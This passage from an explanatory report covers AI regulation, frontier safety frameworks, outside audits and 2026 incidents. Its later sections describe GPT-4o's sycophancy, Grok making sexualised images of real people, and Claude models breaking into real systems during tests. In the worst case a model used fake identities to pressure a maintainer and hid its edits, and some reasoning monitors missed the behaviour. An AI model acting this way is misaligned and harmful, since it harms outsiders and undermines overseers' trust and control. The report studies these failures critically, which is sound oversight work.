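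None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Systems | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Separate high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
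| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. It concerns quality management, so the first official guidance covers how a provider organises its work. The others were still in development.

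### Hindsight

The right test is easy to name in hindsight, so it is fairer to ask whether someone could reasonably have thought of it at the time. In several of these cases, somebody did. The federal bureau warned lenders about school default rates in 2012, and government lawyers questioned income averaging before Robodebt began. Amsterdam did not check whether its model was unfair to parents, but it could reasonably have thought to, because one of the city's earlier fraud tools had treated parenthood as a risk factor.

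The objection that these checks rely on hindsight is stronger where nobody had identified the risk. Rechecking a random sample of decisions partly answers it, because the reviewer does not have to guess the cause of an error beforehand. Someone reviewing a sample of Robodebt decisions could have found the averaging problem without already knowing about it. Random rechecking works less well for discrimination, because the reviewer has to know which groups to compare.

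The ten cases are also all known failures, so they cannot show how often the same checks would raise unnecessary doubts about systems that work well. In one useful counterexample, New York analyzed Apple Card credit decisions and found no unlawful discrimination, despite strong public suspicion.

### Cost and false alarms

Some checks take much more work than others. A trial with 1,300 people in each group, at the first Amsterdam model's flagging rates, would produce about 1,140 flagged applications for experts to re-examine. At two hours each, this would take one person more than a year. Such a trial would be reasonable for a city or a large bank but excessive for a shop that hires ten people a year.

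Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that this year's changes were mostly cosmetic, buying time without solving the problem. The burden is real, but lawmakers can reduce paperwork without reducing testing. For example, the amended Act lets small and medium-sized companies provide simplified technical documentation but still requires them to test. Rechecking 100 debts would have cost almost nothing compared with the A$746 million that Australia refunded.

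False alarms become more likely when a tester makes many comparisons. An auditor who checks eight independent groupings at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if the system treats everyone equally. Amsterdam's eight groupings overlapped, so the exact figure would differ. One remedy is to demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but dividing the 5% risk by eight would increase the sample in the earlier example from about 1,300 to 2,100 people per group. A less demanding option is to treat the first result as a warning and test that gap again on new cases.

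Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 500,000 people in each group, a test would easily detect a gap between 13.7% and 14.0%. Upstart's monitor avoided this by looking for a fairer model only when a gap was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

### Privacy

Testing for discrimination requires data on which groups people belong to, and people may not want an organisation to hold it. American lenders often estimate race instead, which is less accurate. European law gives special protection to sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. This category does not include age or sex, so the rules on sensitive data do not prevent a city from checking whether its model wrongly flags women more often than men.

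*Article 4a* of the amended AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process the protected data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers may do this only if artificial or anonymised data would be inadequate, and that they must secure the protected data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The amendments extend this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems, which often hold the outcome data.

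European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow, with strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Their concern is reasonable because a database of ethnicity built to test for bias could also make discrimination easier. Amsterdam's arrangement is a compromise, though totals for very small groups could still reveal someone's identity.

### When a measure becomes a target

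An organisation that knows exactly how an auditor will judge it may improve its score without improving the system, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. This can happen without dishonesty. Amsterdam's sincere correction for nationality widened the gap for full-time parents, and Meta could meet its housing target just by showing advertisements to fewer people.

Regulators can make their tests harder to game by keeping them secret or changing the measure every year, but then outsiders cannot judge the results or compare them over time.

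A better defence is to publish, alongside the chosen measure, how many people in each group the system flagged rightly and wrongly, and how many it passed rightly and wrongly. Anyone could then calculate all four fairness measures in the Amsterdam section, so a company would find it much harder to hide a growing gap by reporting one good number. The company could still choose which groups to report, and someone would need to recheck a random sample to confirm the counts.

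## What frontier safety frameworks promise, and who checks that they are kept

Developers of the most capable AI models also choose many of the measures by which others judge them, but they have promised to do some testing. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing these models and for the safeguards that each level of danger requires. A developer that follows its framework runs tests before launch, whereas in most of the earlier cases nobody ran the test that mattered by then. The weak points tend to come later, when executives decide what the results mean and how much to publish.

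METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 covered accountability and how the company would update its policy. Eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven covered how testers would draw out a model's full abilities. Some of these frameworks have since changed, but other kinds of governance document also describe procedures more often than they commit to results.

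### Five steps to a release

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. A typical framework leads it through five steps:

1. Define a dangerous level of ability. The developer describes what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. This is a judgement.
2. Test the model. The developer might give some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, then ask experts to score their plans. This is a behavioural check.
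3. Add safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model. Hired attackers can test the filters, but the evidence for security is partly a matter of documents and procedures.
4. Decide whether to release the model. Executives judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. Publish the reasoning. A system card describes one model's tests and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, which cover several models and argue that the overall risk is acceptable.

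Even the second step involves judgement, because someone has to decide how much the difference between a good written plan and an actual weapon matters. A test can also underestimate a model. If a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail, while a tester who allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, admits in a public history of its policy that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

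The fifth step can turn test results into a long argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight main claims to assess the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some of these claims rest on tests of the current models, and one rests partly on experience with earlier models. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A reader can judge whether the claims, if true, would support the conclusion, but would need access to the models and to Anthropic's internal records to check whether they are true.

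### Three frameworks in late 2026

The three best-known frameworks follow roughly these steps but differ in what they require once a model becomes dangerous.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 |
| Danger levels | Separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" | Critical Capability Levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
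| Main consequence | Anthropic applies its planned safeguards and explains in a risk report why it is going ahead | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Further assessment and safeguards, which start in proportion to the risk at the tracked levels |
| Changes in 2026 | A complete rewrite in February, then four smaller revisions | A second framework for legal compliance in May; a rewrite of the first announced in August | Tracked levels and stricter security in April |

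OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the clearest conditions for release. In September the company applied the framework's top level, Critical, for the first time, to the cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards. It allows the release of a model at this level if the safeguards are good enough, which is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI released Astra.

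OpenAI had already begun to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, which is substantial for a safeguard. It is less clear who runs the process. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

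Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates the assessment of a model's inherent risk from the safeguards that reduce it. In a post updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) promises to decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. Its tracked capability levels let it respond before a model reaches a critical level. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-funded non-government groups.

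Anthropic's original promise was easier to check than its current one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company aims to meet the stricter industry recommendations but declines to promise to do so alone. It also describes the items in its safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

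Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument has some merit, since a promise that a company would abandon under competitive pressure protects nobody. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Under the new policy, it still commits to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The strength of an argument is much easier to dispute than whether Anthropic had paused, which an outsider could have seen fairly easily.

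### Who approves the decision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Anthropic needs their approval for a report only if its case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already create much of the risk.

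At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. So at both companies, the people who interpret the tests work for the company that wants to sell the model. At Upstart and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, the people who interpreted the tests also worked for the organization with a stake in the results, though the department wanted to save money rather than sell a product.

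Anthropic has several internal checks that could expose a misleading risk report if someone is willing to speak up. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

The outside checks are narrow. About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A full external review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent readers from properly judging the report's conclusions. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

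When a full review takes place, the rules are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act choose and pay their auditors without comparable approval from anyone outside management.

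### California's SB 53

Until 2026 these frameworks were voluntary almost everywhere outside the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January and made some of the promises enforceable. It places four main duties on the largest developers:

- Publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
- Follow it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the assessments made under the framework.
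- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that minimum, three violations would cost at most 0.6% of a year's revenue, and the share would be smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are far above it. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover. Reputation and the threat of a lawsuit probably matter more than the fine.

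The law leaves the content of the promises to the developer. This lets rules keep up with the technology, but makes precise promises riskier than vague ones, because a developer can only be shown to have broken a promise that somebody can test. One response is to write a separate document for the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that went beyond the law. A court could therefore enforce the new framework, but not the one OpenAI treats as its main guide.

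The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is likely because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a stolen password or a breached server ordinarily does not. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, but an official relying on mandatory reports would not have learned of it.

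*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the law's basic design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to choose their methods and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check the claims. The aim is partly to gather evidence for better laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

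The Carnegie report also acknowledges that the checking is underdeveloped. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. SB 53 does not itself require an outside audit. After finishing their work on the report, three contributors joined organisations with a stake in the matter. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves.

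### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Its case rests on a simple comparison of documents, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) set out in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI must also give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier requires different safeguards. The company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the tiers do not appear in any of the three system cards.

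The system cards do contain tests, but these were run under the Preparedness Framework, which was also the basis for Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, this older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control, so its test results cannot fully replace those promised under the other framework. The omission is especially awkward because OpenAI published the Astra system card less than two months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

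OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks, and said the governance framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

This is an allegation by a watchdog, not a finding by a court or regulator. The outcome depends partly on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, which a regulator could check by asking for the dated assessments of all three models. If OpenAI did assign them, the claim that it ignored its framework would be weaker, but it might still have to publish a summary, because SB 53 requires one for each new frontier model. The outcome also depends on whether a different kind of test, reported under a different name, can satisfy the promise.

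Anyone could have spotted this problem without running a model, by comparing the framework with the first system card in June. Such a comparison can show that an assessment is missing, but not whether Astra is likely to escape human control.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU asks for more, at least in its written rules. Developers of general-purpose AI can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on large models. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025.

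A signatory writes a framework, identifies and analyses the risks, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, and reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. The code singles out the same four risks as OpenAI's governance framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the code's requirements. Signatories must normally test their own models and also bring in independent evaluators. They can go without independent evaluators if, for example, they can show that a model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

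These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate may be the most useful, because officials could repeat a developer's behavioural checks instead of relying on its account of them. Developing good tests may take years, as with TikTok's feed.

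In Europe, developers send their full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances. Outside researchers therefore could not easily repeat the Midas Project's exercise with those reports.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

A second dispute, about Anthropic, depended on evidence that the public could not see. One of the company's danger levels covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, because other dangers could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic considers the level reached if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, much of it plausibly due to automation.

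Anthropic gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If each year developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double the rate, two years' progress happens in one, so it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In Anthropic's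 example, that would mean growth of about 76 times a year, compared with 81 for a speed-up of exactly two, a trivial difference given how uncertain such estimates are.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

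METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was an index that combines many tests of ability into one score:

| Measure of acceleration | Estimate |
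|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| When METR included models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. These numbers can't establish whether the true figure is above or below two, but they do support METR's main criticism, that the public report made a close and uncertain call sound more settled than it was.

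Anthropic then changed its position. It had already warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in an amended prospectus that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, stated that this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

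The distinction could affect whether Anthropic needs a full external review, which is compulsory when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic only expects to cross it, the company could argue that no current model triggers the requirement. It would be simpler to require the review whether the company determines that it has crossed the threshold or that it expects to.

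METR had also found Anthropic's reasoning on automated research inadequate before. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. This is a good argument for outside review, since an ordinary reader would have had little basis for the same objection.

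### What outside assessors may publish

Both companies have since given outsiders much deeper access, on terms that vary considerably. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company.

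| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Anything, because Anthropic could veto the review; it made no redactions |
| METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered |
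| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

The October review shows that outside reviewers need access as well as independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. They could find flaws in the argument, but even very able experts couldn't tell from the report alone whether the tests behind it had gone as Anthropic described.

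Readers of the November assessment could not see most of the data that the evaluators had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals, but outsiders cannot check it.

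METR negotiated the right to share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. They learned less from the first audits of Facebook and TikTok about the obligations those audits skipped. But METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and other experts, who might read it differently, can't examine it.

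METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so it is more independent than an accounting firm that depends on a platform's fees. It still depends on the company for access, and an assessor that published something unwelcome might worry that it wouldn't be invited back. A regulator with a legal right to the same records would not have that worry.

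### Models that companies held back

The strongest evidence that the tests can change decisions comes from OpenAI. Reuters reported that in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

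OpenAI's decision resembles Amsterdam's decision to stop Smart Check, with the advantage that OpenAI acted before the public used the model. Unlike Upstart, which rejected its monitor's limit on lost accuracy, OpenAI gave up a commercially valuable release because of a behavioural check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a series of controls: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and added protections against misuse at release. The company acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

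OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month. To judge whether it met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed, an outsider would need the pass mark, both models' scores and an assurance that the tests had not changed. The new embedded assessors could check all of this if it falls within their scope.

Anthropic has slowed down too, though at an earlier stage. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to areas such as alignment. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is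 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the announcement as a pause in general releases, which would be a larger step than delaying the training of one model.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, and that its shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much. Moving 100 specialists still takes real effort, and a company interested only in appearances could have done less. But Amodei presented the delay as a decision to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, not as a response required by a test result. The Responsible Scaling Policy allows the company to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, so it could have started training in November without necessarily breaking a written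 promise.

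## How frontier models behaved once they were running

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. The update had passed the company's launch tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

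OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had missed the problem.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

The fault came from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the Model Spec. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score.

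An invented example shows how that can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest criticism of someone's business plan gets 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if user ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores 6.9 and the honest one 6.8. OpenAI believes something like this happened when it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

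The update then went through four kinds of check:

| Check before launch | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |
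| Safety tests | No obstacle to launch | They focused mostly on malicious users seeking help to cause harm |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People may like being flattered |

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar problem when it judged its model by the decisions of the staff who were supposed to correct it.

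OpenAI released the update on the strength of good quantitative results, despite its testers' vague doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A suitable test would have taken little effort. A tester could show the model the same bad business plan many times, in messages where the user sounds proud of it, and count how often the model endorses it. If the old version endorsed the plan 10% of the time and the new one 30%, about 60 conversations with each version would usually be enough to detect the change. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

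OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can easily check the announcements, but not whether OpenAI now takes testers' doubts more seriously. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is consistent with its promise to do so. All of this rests on OpenAI's own account, which omits test scores and the number of testers who had doubts.

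### Grok's images of real people

Nobody had tested GPT-4o for a fault that the written rules discouraged. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had a more specific rule. Its acceptable use policy forbade depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. Yet around New Year 2026, users of the social network X posted photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

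X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. Five days later, it announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The policy prohibited certain uses, but a rule for users has little effect if the software carries out forbidden requests. Before launch, xAI could have submitted a few hundred such requests, using photographs of consenting adults, and counted the refusals.

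Later in January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. The investigation was still open when X published its latest risk assessment in late 2026, so the Commission has not yet made findings on its suspicions about Grok.

### Anthropic's four intrusions

Ordinary users exposed the first two failures. Several more came to light during tests in the summer of 2026. Developers often switch off safeguards for such tests to see how much a model can do. A common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network.

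On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It found a fourth in August, among records its first search had missed. One outside partner had built all of these tests. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

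| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data from a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
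| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it noticed the mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed.

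The company changed its mind after running experiments. Staff restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and altered the evidence available to the model. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed individual pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly.

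Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. But it also found that every model kept to its assigned exercise and that none tried to hide what it had done. When staff added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. This is the company's own assessment, but it has given METR wide access to the records and staff for an independent investigation.

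Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Its system cards had described milder forms of both problems, so staff knew what to look for. But they had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have detected the behaviour. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught it reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Meta's auditor made a comparable mistake when it used users' stated ages to determine who was a minor, since both checks relied on a description from a source with a reason to get it wrong.

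### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in the same month. To measure what a capable attacker could do, it had deliberately given its models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

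In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic had seen no such concealment in its own four incidents.

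The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, though the model also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed that instruction. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

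The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged the behaviour up to three days sooner.

### Telling the model that its target was real

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken about whom it was attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. Software running long tasks regularly replaces a model's full history with a summary, and the researchers made use of the fact that an experimenter can edit this summary.

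1. They produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, with no internet access, supplied realistic responses.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

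The added information changed how the model answered questions about the attack, but it did not stop the model from attacking. With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in only three of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

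Mythos 5 often attacked in circumstances where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A tester who only questioned the model would have missed this. Five of the other six models in this comparison did the same. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

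Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the models' reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but had too little information about it to confirm this.

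Mythos 5's behaviour can be defended on the grounds that the replay was a simulation, so a model that treated it as one was correct. That defence is weakened because Mythos 5 did not consistently recognise simulations. In a larger simulated experiment, it said in fewer than one run in ten that its results were fabricated, and it more often described the services it reached as real than as simulated.

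That larger experiment tested eight models in 100 scenarios. Each model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
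| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
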